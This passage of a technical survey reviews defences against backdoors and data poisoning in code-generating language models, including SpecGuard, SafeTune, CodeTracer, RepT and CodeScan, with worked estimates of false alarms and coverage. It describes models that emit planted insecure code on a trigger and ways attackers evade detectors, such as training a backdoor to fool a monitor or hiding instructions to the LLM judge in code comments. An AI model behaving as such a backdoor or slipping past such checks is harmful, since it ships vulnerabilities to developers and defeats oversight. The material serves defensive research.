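The rewrite has to keep the information the model needs to write correct code. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rewrite with only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs, no attack succeeded, but Qwen2.5-Coder's share of correct code fell from 45.9% to 17.1%. Two engineers checked 100 normal rewrites and found that 80 were complete, 17 had minor defects and three had lost important requirements. The model also has to process every token twice, although an optimised version wrote 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds.

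Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on what any attacker can achieve. A stronger trigger changes the scores more, but it also raises *D*, which lowers the weight. They calculate that the remaining change can never exceed 1/(βe), or about 0.25. The proof assumes that *D* is about as large as the change itself, but *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token out of 32,000 by 10, *D* would be only 0.06, and 9.2 of the 10 points would remain. The tested attacks evidently changed many scores at once, but an attacker could try to train a backdoor that changes only a few.

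Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence also fails if the trigger is a functional requirement, such as a request for special handling of the input `0xDEAD`. It would not help against triggerless poisoning either, because both versions of the request describe the attacked task and would lead to the payload. For web code, the rewriting model would need different training, because a request to make a page safe against malicious scripts is a requirement the model should follow, not a matter of style.

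### Using a small clean model as a reference

A defender can also compare two models on the same request. Many services already do this to save time, using a technique called speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. If the large model gives a proposed token the probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the large model accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). On average, the share of accepted tokens is

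α = Σ min(*p*, *q*),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 1 if the models agree completely. Suppose a poisoned model has just seen its trigger and gives `jinja2` a probability of 0.9 and `render_template` 0.1, while a clean draft model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then α is only 0.2.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when the acceptance rate in speculative decoding is unusual. It requires a clean draft model and some normal requests for comparison, but adds almost no computation if the service already uses speculative decoding.

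One payload used to test SpecGuard was ordinary-looking Python that switches off certificate checks. The draft model predicted most of this code correctly, so the payload lowered the acceptance rate by only 0.165, compared with 0.508 for a short fixed response. SpecGuard still separated triggered requests from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.927. When the backdoor promoted a brand without using any fixed text, the ROC-AUC was 0.572, little better than chance.

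False alarms would be a problem. In tests with four other backdoors, catching 95% of the triggered requests required flagging between 3.3% and 9.7% of the clean ones. If 100 out of a million requests contained a trigger, even the lower rate would cause about 33,000 false alarms. A service could send flagged requests to another model, as Wen and colleagues suggest, but nobody could review them all by hand.

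The SpecGuard paper concludes that attackers who hide from SpecGuard must weaken their own attack, but one of its results contradicts this. When a backdoored model was trained to imitate the draft model, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, while SpecGuard's ROC-AUC fell to 0.557.

### Filtering and rewriting hardware prompts

Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, combine a check during use with a filter on the training data. The filter examines both halves of each training example:

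- **The prompt:** A classifier gives it a risk score, having learned from scores based on suspicious words and numbers. SafeTune generates several paraphrases and keeps the one with the lowest score.
- **The code:** SafeTune draws a data-flow graph, which shows how values pass from one signal to another. A neural network trained on known hardware Trojans (hidden malicious circuits) examines the graph, and SafeTune drops the example if it looks like one.

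Once the model is in use, another language model paraphrases each incoming prompt to remove possible triggers. The table shows the attack success rates with each part of the defence.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtering the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing prompts during use | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Training on the filtered data yielded about as much correct code as training on the original data. But filtering barely weakened the attacks, even though the Trojans in the dataset were all variations on the same 70 originals, which should have made the test easy. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how many poisoned examples the filter caught, so it may have missed most of them, or the few it missed may have been enough for the attacks to work.

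Paraphrasing accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but a third of the attacks still succeeded. With both defences, Trojans in one type of design, a PIC microcontroller, succeeded 72% of the time in the Qwen model and 64% in CodeLlama. Some triggers may depend on the meaning of a prompt, which a good paraphrase preserves. Paraphrasing would probably achieve little against triggerless poisoning, because the developer would still be asking for the attacked task.

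*RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026), a later paper by three members of the same team, describes a method for repairing poisoned models without detecting anything. A small clean model first learns from 5,000 trusted examples. The poisoned model then trains on trusted examples while learning to imitate the clean model, its teacher, in both outputs and internal representations. With the best teachers, attack success fell from 91% to 16% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 94% to 18% in a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on the trusted examples without a teacher reduced it to 30% and 24%, respectively. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the flaw, but doesn't find out what the attacker planted either.

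### From a reported flaw to the training files

Training-data attribution means working out which training examples caused a particular output. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example, see whether the output changes, and repeat for every example. With 80,000 examples, that would take 80,000 training runs. Faster methods estimate the effect of each example, often from gradients, but developers rarely store the gradients from training.

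CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built for code completion models, avoids both approaches. It searches the fine-tuning data for code with the same flaw as the reported answer:

1. A user reports an insecure completion along with the prompt that led to it.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, turns the report into a structured description of the flaw. This includes the type of flaw, the insecure snippet, a general form of it, other ways of writing it, and disguises an attacker might use.
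3. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions. A code model called UniXcoder turns each function, as well as the reported snippet, into an embedding.
4. CodeTracer scores each file by its most similar function and keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
5. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour.

The developer can then remove the flagged files and retrain the model.

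The score in step 4 is

*H*(*c*, *d*) = max<sub>i</sub> cos(*f*(*c*), *f*(*d*<sub>i</sub>)).

Here *c* is the reported snippet, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub> are the functions in the training file *d*, *f* is the embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. If a file has three functions with similarities of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.92, its score is the highest of these, 0.92, rather than their average, 0.49. An attacker therefore can't hide a payload by surrounding it with harmless functions.

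Gao and colleagues tested eight backdoor attacks, including SIMPLE, COVERT and three versions of CodeBreaker, on the same three flaws that Yan and colleagues used for CodeScan. They fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. The TrojanPuzzle attack used 140 poisoned files because it needs several versions of each one.

CodeTracer missed, on average, at most 3% of the poisoned files in every combination. The attacks had succeeded on 17% to 89% of the targeted prompts, and retraining without the flagged files reduced the success rate to 3% or less. Tracing an incident took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33.

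The description of the flaw seems to matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues left it out, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% of the Jinja2 poison. Detectors that had no incident to start from did worse. The static analyser CodeQL missed 47% to 100%, and clustering missed 55% to 91%.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per incident, so its precision in the tests with 20 poisoned files was only 22% to 44%. A developer who just wants to clean the dataset can accept losing these files, since even 72 are less than 0.1% of the clean data. But Gao and colleagues present their work as a way to find out who planted a bug, and that would require someone to check every flagged file before accusing its owner. Some of the clean files may contain the same flaw by accident, and CodeTracer cannot distinguish them from files that were poisoned deliberately.

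CodeTracer also worked on a much larger dataset, missing at most 2% of the Jinja2 poison among 8 million clean files and the same number of poisoned files as before. It checks only 500 files per search, so it can't wrongly flag more than 500 clean files or find more than 500 poisoned ones. A developer facing a bigger attack would have to raise the limit or search again. With the limit raised to 5,000 on the smaller dataset, CodeTracer missed at most 4% of the poison.

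Two attempts to evade CodeTracer had little success. In the first, the attacker put unrelated code into the same function as the payload to change its embedding, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files. In the second, the attacker added comments instructing the language model not to analyse the surrounding code, and CodeTracer missed 2%.

### When a report is missing or false

The incident reveals the vulnerability family, so the defender doesn't have to choose one in advance. CodeTracer might trace a flaw that nobody had thought to scan for, if the language model can describe it correctly.

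Tracing can begin only after someone notices the flaw, and attackers choose payloads that are easy to overlook. A Flask page with the direct Jinja2 call looks and works like any other, so the first person to notice might be an attacker who exploits it. Removing the poisoned files afterwards doesn't repair programs that developers have already shipped. Gao and colleagues generated the reports for their experiments from completions they knew to be malicious, so the results show how well CodeTracer works after a report, but not how likely a report is. A check such as SpecGuard could select answers for review, but a person or another tool would still have to decide which are insecure.

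A report also covers only one flaw. In one experiment, the training data contained poison from four attacks, and Gao and colleagues counted CodeTracer as successful when it found only the files behind the reported completion. A developer would want to remove the poison from all four attacks. If an attacker had planted flaws from two vulnerability families, the second could stay in the model until someone reported it.

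Gao and colleagues assume that users report incidents honestly, but they warn that an attacker could invent one. For example, a false report about a safe function might lead a developer to delete good training files, or cast suspicion on the people who wrote them. They suggest having a person review each report before the search begins.

Even an honest report can lead to the wrong conclusion. If a clean model writes a line that makes a server listen on every network interface because such lines are common in tutorials, a user may report it as a planted flaw. CodeTracer would probably flag some of the tutorials, because it searches for similar code and doesn't test whether that code caused the model's answer.

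### Tracing through the model's activations

RepT, a method by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, uses the model itself to link an unwanted answer to training examples. It describes each training example by a vector *h* that joins two parts, both from the same layer of the model. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The other is a gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activation there would have to change to make the answer more probable. RepT calculates the same kind of vector for the reported prompt and answer, then ranks the training examples by similarity:

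*I* = cos(*h*<sub>train</sub>, *h*<sub>report</sub>).

The vectors describe the model's activations rather than its billions of parameters, so they are much smaller than ordinary gradients. RepT usually takes them from the layer that differs most from the one before it, or from the last layer if no single layer stands out.

Li and colleagues tested it on three general chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, 250 of them poisoned so that the trigger "TY" changed the sentiment of the answer. On average, at least 99.9% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. The figure was below 10% for the methods based on ordinary gradients and would have been 5% for random selection.

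Another test was closer to triggerless poisoning. The training data contained 900 clean examples and 100 with a factual error, such as giving the symbol for silver as "Na". None had an added trigger. Of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest, between 88% and 98% contained the error. However, the wrong answers all contained the same word, whereas insecure code can vary from program to program.

RepT might work less well on code because it uses only the first token of the answer. In the Flask example, the first token of the insecure completion is `with`, which also begins much harmless code, and `jinja2` comes later. An investigator could move the start of the reported answer to just before `jinja2`, but would then have to find the matching place in every training file. Ordinary code files aren't divided into prompts and answers.

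RepT also requires the model's weights and a stored vector for every training example, while CodeTracer needs only the training data and the report. But RepT doesn't need a language model to recognise the flaw in each file, as CodeTracer does. If RepT worked on code, it might trace disguised payloads that CodeTracer's language model misses, although someone would still have to recognise the first insecure answer.

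## What is gained and lost by naming the family

A defender who names a vulnerability family can search for it more precisely, but the search covers fewer vulnerabilities. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what attackers are likely to plant and how much trouble a false alarm causes.

| | Family named | Family not named |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the listed families, and only the tasks and libraries in the prompts | In principle any family, but only if the flaw matches a rule, the judge recognises it, or it leaves a trace |
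| False alarms | Few per family, but every added family brings more | One test instead of many, but ordinary insecure code can set it off |
| Cost | Up to six hours per family for a clean model, plus the work of writing prompts | A static analyser is cheap, while other methods need a large model or many hours |
| Access | The model's answers as text | Usually the training data, the weights or token probabilities |
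| Attackers who adapt | They can choose an unlisted family | They can disguise the payload or train the model to hide the trace |

The choice of detection method often depends on access to the model. A customer who sees only the model's text output has few options besides a scan like CodeScan, which needs little access but a lot of knowledge about the flaw and the task.

### Coverage, and attackers who read the list

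Suppose a defender's list covers a share *c* of likely attacks, and the family-specified detector has a recall of *s* on those. The detector then catches *c* × *s* of the likely attacks. A family-agnostic detector with a recall of *a* catches more if *a* > *c* × *s*.

With the invented values *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.95, the family-specified detector catches 57% of attacks. An agnostic detector would do worse with a recall of 0.5 and better with a recall of 0.65.

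A list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses contains only 2.6% of the catalogue but probably covers a much larger share of likely attacks. However, *c* also depends on the prompts. If the listed families account for 60% of attacks but the prompts suit only half of the tasks and libraries involved, *c* is 0.3 and the scan catches 28.5%. Existing prompt collections have large gaps. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used 81 Python prompts from a public dataset, designed to bring out only 12 of the top 25 weaknesses on the 2021 list.

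Nobody has measured *c*. The recalls in published experiments can't be used in the formula either, because CodeScan's recall is measured over models and Semgrep's over training examples.

If a share *v* of attackers read the list and choose a family outside it, the family-specified detector catches (1 − *v*) × *c* × *s*. Attackers can also look for weak spots in an agnostic detector. If its recall against those who do is *b*, it catches (1 − *v*) × *a* + *v* × *b*. The table uses the same invented values for *c* and *s*, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1.

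| Attackers who adapt | Caught with the family named | Caught without naming it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% |
| Half | 28.5% | 30% |
| All | 0% | 10% |

The agnostic detector does better once more than 41% of attackers adapt, but if *b* were 0, it would never do better. Not naming the family helps against well-informed attackers only if the detector has some recall that they can't eliminate.

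It is unclear how much of its recall an agnostic detector would keep against attackers who adapt to it. Attackers can test a payload against Semgrep's public rules, or rewrite it until a language model no longer flags it. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built to recover triggers is helped by the fact that part of a trigger often activates a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker could train the model not to react to partial triggers. The paper raises a similar concern about probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes detected planted bad behaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 in controlled tests, but an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

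Without measurements of *b*, or of what attackers lose by switching to an unlisted family, the choice between the approaches rests partly on guesswork.

### False alarms when scanning a model

CodeScan flagged 2 of 27 clean models, or 7.4%. A defender with a long list of families scans the same model many times, and each scan could raise a false alarm. If false alarms are independent and equally likely for every family, the chance of at least one in *n* scans is 1 − (25/27)<sup>n</sup>. The last column gives this chance at each end of the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate of a single scan.

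| Families scanned | Clean models flagged, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 0.9% to 24% |
| 10 | 54% | 9% to 94% |
| 25 | 85% | 20% to over 99% |

The false alarms may not be independent. If a model tends to write garbled code that the judge misreads, several scans of that model may go wrong while other models pass them all, so fewer models would get at least one false alarm. But the 7.4% is already lower because Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore `s.bind("", 0)`. A defender with 25 families would have to find out which harmless or common lines to exempt in each.

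Each scan would need a false positive rate of about 0.3% for 25 scans to flag no more than 7.4% of clean models. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take around 970 scans of clean models with no false positives, and Yan and colleagues had nine per family.

False alarms are less serious if someone checks each alarm. CodeScan shows the code it finds, usually a few lines, and 25 scans of a clean model would produce about two false alarms on average. Reading them takes little time, but the reader has to tell a planted flaw from a common bad habit. The scanner would also have to continue after a dismissed alarm, because the real payload might start with a token it hasn't tried yet.

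An agnostic scanner tests each model once, so its false alarms don't add up in this way. But its error rate may also be estimated from very few clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for traces of a trigger in the weight changes from fine-tuning. It raises an alarm if a model scores higher than every clean model in a reference group. The scanner caught all the backdoored models in the paper, but it also flagged two of six clean models in a later test, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

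Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms without missing any of the 50 backdoored models in that test. But zero false alarms in six clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 46%. For one family of models, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

### False alarms when filtering training data

Semgrep found about 60% of Improta's poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 91 of the 1,200 clean ones. Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on a dataset with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. If Semgrep performed equally well on a similar dataset, it would find 12 poisoned files, miss eight, and raise about 6,070 false alarms. Only about one flagged file in 500 would be poisoned.

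CodeTracer, which starts from a reported flaw and checks at most 500 files, flagged roughly 80 to 240 times fewer clean files in a dataset of this size. The tools and data differ too much for an exact comparison, but the search is clearly much easier when the flaw is known.

If the defender deletes every flagged file, the 6,070 false alarms would remove 7.6% of the clean data, which may be acceptable. If someone has to review the files, a language model could go through them first. At CodeTracer's rate of about $0.33 per 500 files, checking all the flagged files would cost around $4.

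This second check would still flag about 910 clean files even at a false positive rate of 15%, the lowest among the leading models in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*. The real number would probably be higher, because the files that Semgrep flags are the ones that look dangerous.

### The cost of a long list

When a model is clean, CodeScan can run for its full six-hour limit on every family. Scanning for ten families could therefore take 60 hours, and scanning for 25 could take 150, unless the defender runs scans in parallel. Yan and colleagues used about 2,800 GPU hours to fine-tune their 117 models, or about 24 per model, so checking a model for 25 families could take longer than fine-tuning it.

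Scans of poisoned models often end earlier than scans of clean ones, but only if the defender scans for the planted flaw. A model with a single planted flaw behaves like a clean one when scanned for any other. If the planted family is on a list of 25 and the defender scans in random order, they will scan an average of 12 other families first, which could take up to 72 hours. Even the model in which Yan and colleagues planted all three flaws took 9.1 hours in total to scan.

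The language model that judges the code adds almost nothing to the cost of a scan. In Yan and colleagues' cost breakdown for some of the backdoored models that CodeScan detected, the certificate flaw required the most questions to the judge, an average of 201 per scan, which together cost less than two cents. Generating the completions presumably takes most of the scan time.

### CodeScan without a named family

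CodeScan's method uses the family in two places, the question to the judge and the prompts. A defender who wanted to leave the family out would find the question much easier to change.

The judge recognises fewer payloads when the question does not name the flaw. The benchmark of disguised code contains 60 samples of the three flaws in CodeScan's main tests. GPT-5 mini recognised all 60 when the question named the flaw and 52 when it did not. GPT-5.4 recognised 59 and 44 respectively.

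The defender can avoid most of this loss by asking about every family on a list, one at a time. This is affordable because CodeScan's grouping leaves so few pieces of code to judge. For the certificate flaw, asking 25 times as many questions would have cost about 47 cents per scan.

This change would help even a defender who keeps prompts for particular families. *Security of LLM-generated Code* notes that a prompt designed to bring out one weakness can also lead to code with others. Asking more questions about the same completions would cover more families, though each question could add false alarms.

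Removing the family from the prompts is harder because the grouping relies on similar tasks. CodeScan continues with a structure only if it is clearly the most common and at least six of the 20 completions share it. If the 20 prompts came from 20 different tasks and only one asked for a Flask page, the Jinja2 payload might appear once and the scanner would treat it as noise. Using three tasks with six or seven prompts each might not solve the problem, because if each task had its own typical first line, the three groups would be about the same size and the scan would stop there.

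The judge could instead read all 20 completions ungrouped. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this with named flaws, asking the judge to look for a vulnerable pattern that the completions shared. This version flagged 3 of the 27 clean models, one more than CodeScan, and took almost three hours on average, compared with 58 minutes for CodeScan. But 20 unrelated tasks have no shared pattern, and a judge that reported isolated flaws would flag almost every model.

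Each task therefore needs its own prompts and its own scan, so the defender needs a list of tasks instead of a list of flaws. Tran and colleagues used 220 use cases from 11 fields, such as healthcare and finance, to create their poisoned data. Scanning a clean model for 220 tasks at six hours each would take 55 days.

For triggerless poisoning, a test with far fewer completions might be enough. Since the task alone makes the model produce the payload, the defender could have the model complete the prompts without appending any tokens. With 20 prompts for each of 220 tasks, this takes 4,400 completions, whereas a complete scan of a single task takes up to 640,000 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The test would miss backdoors, and nobody seems to have tried it on poisoned code models.

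### Finding the right prompts

Several tools generate prompts for security tests. An early one, *CodeLMSec Benchmark* (2023), approximately inverts a code model to find prompts that would lead it to write vulnerable code. It uses few-shot prompting, which means showing the model a few examples of what it should produce, and doesn't need access to the weights.

Later tools generate more natural prompts. *PurpCode* (2025) has a language model write requests based on known vulnerabilities. In one of its strategies, the model writes a neutral-looking instruction that a programmer could carry out securely or insecurely, which is close to what CodeScan needs.

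Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, went further in automating the process:

1. A language model turns examples from MITRE's catalogue into realistic coding tasks and removes any mention of attacks or vulnerabilities.
2. The model under test answers each prompt, and Semgrep checks the code. Prompts that lead to a flaw become starting points.
3. A language model rephrases a starting prompt, then rephrases the result, and so on. If *p* is the chance that the old prompt leads to vulnerable code and *p*′ the chance for the new one, the method accepts the new prompt with probability min(1, *p*′/*p*).

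The method always accepts a new prompt if the chance rises. If the chance falls from 40% to 30%, for example, the method accepts the prompt three quarters of the time. This produced 80,000 prompts, which Einstein and colleagues used to improve the standing instructions that models receive before each request.

The tool still depends on a list, because all the starting prompts come from the CWE Top 25. Rephrasing can change a task's setting from a shop to a hospital, but it is unlikely to produce a prompt involving a weakness that none of the starting prompts involved.

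SecureForge also looks for prompts that make the model under test write insecure code, while CodeScan needs prompts to which a clean model responds securely. A defender could therefore use the prompts that SecureForge discards in step 2, which involve dangerous tasks but led to no detected flaw. The defender would have to sort the prompts with a different, trusted model. If the suspect model were used, triggerless poisoning would make it write insecure code for the attacked task, and the most revealing prompts would be excluded.

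Broad prompts also bring out many flaws that nobody planted. Einstein and colleagues tested leading models from early 2026 on 250 harmless prompts. The models wrote code with a detectable vulnerability 23% of the time, even though the instructions asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid. The researchers had chosen tasks that tend to produce insecure code, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

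This rate would be a serious problem for a scan without named families. If each completion had a 23% chance of containing a flaw, about 30% of 20-completion batches would have six or more vulnerable completions. These would form a suspicious group only if they had the same structure, and often they would not. But a full scan examines tens of thousands of batches, so even rare coincidences would cause false alarms.

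A defender could also generate text without a prompt, so that the topics come from the model. In the Harry Potter experiment from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one of 512 outputs touched on the backdoor's subject, but the paper's method ranked it second for suspiciousness, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Generating many outputs and examining only the most suspicious ones might therefore reveal an attacked topic, although this was one output from one model, and the payload was not insecure code.

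### Using both approaches together

Improta calls static analysis a useful first-stage defence despite its errors, and suggests combining it with dynamic analysis, which tests code by running it. A company that fine-tunes its own model could combine the approaches as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates from the training data, then search the rest for insecure code of any kind and delete the flagged files.
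2. After fine-tuning, scan the model for the families that would do the most damage and for any that the first search found unusually often.
3. Use every set of prompts to look for all the listed families.
4. Once the model is in use, trace each reported flaw to its training files, and add its family to the list along with suitable prompts.

The first search can shorten the later scans. If it reduced the list from 25 families to three, scanning a clean model would take at most 18 hours instead of 150, and the chance of a false alarm would fall from 85% to 21%. This helps only if the three include the planted family. If Semgrep missed the poison completely, its results would not show which families to scan.

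Someone who has only the finished model could start by comparing it with the model it came from. The method by Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea picks the three most suspicious tasks out of 141, and CodeScan could then examine those in detail. Nobody has tested this combination on code.

With the invented recalls of 57% and 50%, two detectors that miss attacks independently would catch 78.5% of attacks if an alarm from either one counted. Requiring both alarms would reduce false positives but catch only 28.5%. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. A payload that gets past a language model during filtering may well get past the one CodeScan uses as its judge, so using the same model for both adds little protection.

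### The same few flaws

CodeScan and CodeTracer have the best results of the detectors tested on insecure code, but researchers tested both mainly on the same three flaws: direct use of Jinja2, disabled certificate checks and connections on every network interface. Both sets of payloads come from the work on CodeBreaker, so the results are weak evidence of how well either detector works on other families.

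The additional tests of CodeScan added only two vulnerability families, and attacks already use others. Tran and colleagues planted five families, three of which appear in none of these tests: SQL injection, operating system command injection and improper input validation.

The evidence for agnostic detectors doesn't fill the gap, because Improta does not break down Semgrep's results by family, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a single trigger for all their insecure-code models.

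The three usual flaws also suit CodeScan because in each, the attacker adds or changes a piece of code, such as a function call or a setting, that the scanner can recover. Improper input validation, the flaw that Tran and colleagues planted most successfully, often consists of a missing check. To catch it, CodeScan would have to recover the ordinary code around the gap, and the judge would have to detect the missing check from a fragment of about 60 tokens.
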